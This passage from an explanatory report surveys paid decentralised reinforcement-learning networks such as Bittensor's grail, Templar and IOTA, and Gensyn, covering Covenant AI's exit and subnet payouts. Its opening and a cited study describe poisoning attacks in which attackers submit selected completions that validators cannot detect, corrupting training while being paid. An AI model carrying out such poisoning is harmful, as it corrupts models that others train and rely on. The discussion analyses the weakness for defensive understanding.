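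If the validator can't detect the attack, as with carefully selected genuine outputs, p is zero. No deposit is then large enough to deter it, and the network pays the attacker for its work.

### Which paid networks still run

In their study of poisoned completions, Blagoev and colleagues wrote that they knew of no active reinforcement learning system that paid its contributors. This claim was plausible when they released the study in November 2025. Although Learn Bittensor's *grail* page had listed the subnet in September 2025, with about 1% of the tokens Bittensor issued, TAO Daily's *One Covenant*, from around November, describes grail as checking model outputs, with reinforcement learning planned next. The undated report on grail-v0 cites an October 2025 paper and describes a live run on Bittensor. At least one such system had therefore existed by the time the study appeared in conference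 proceedings in July 2026, although it may no longer have been active.

Covenant AI, the company behind Templar and grail, left Bittensor in April 2026. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network and suspending payments to Covenant's subnets (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'*, 2026). Steeves, who had co-authored the Gauntlet paper with Dare a year earlier, denied that he could suspend payments (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, 2026). Whoever is right, a stake-weighted median can't protect against the people who control a network's upgrades, because they can change the scoring rule itself. Three people managed Bittensor's upgrades. Gauntlet had a similar weakness, because the validator with the most stake supplied the checkpoints and the list of top contributors.

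Covenant said its work would continue elsewhere, but it is unclear whether grail still pays anyone for rollouts. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live*, another promotional article, reports that Steeves replaced Templar within days with a pre-training project that uses a different mechanism. Bittensor was still active in October 2026, and its documentation describes Yuma as the rule in use, with some subnets on the newer version.

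An active subnet doesn't necessarily pay its contributors. Gaspar cites figures from April 2026 showing that 67 of 128 subnets destroyed at least 99% of the tokens meant for contributors. One reason was that contributors tend to sell their tokens, which could reduce a subnet's future funding.

IOTA may be the closest successor to grail on Bittensor. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) presents its design for pre-training one model across many unreliable machines. A press release, BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026), announces plans to let developers post-train models on IOTA's network too. Post-training can include reinforcement learning, but the release doesn't mention paid rollouts.

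Two other companies, Nous Research and Gensyn, built their own networks. Nous, which develops the Psyche training network, had earlier wound down a Bittensor subnet, according to Gaspar. Gensyn's Verde needs only one honest contributor per task, whereas Yuma needs an honest majority of stake. However, Gensyn has archived RL Swarm, its open reinforcement learning network. There may therefore have been no open reinforcement learning run with paid contributors in October 2026.
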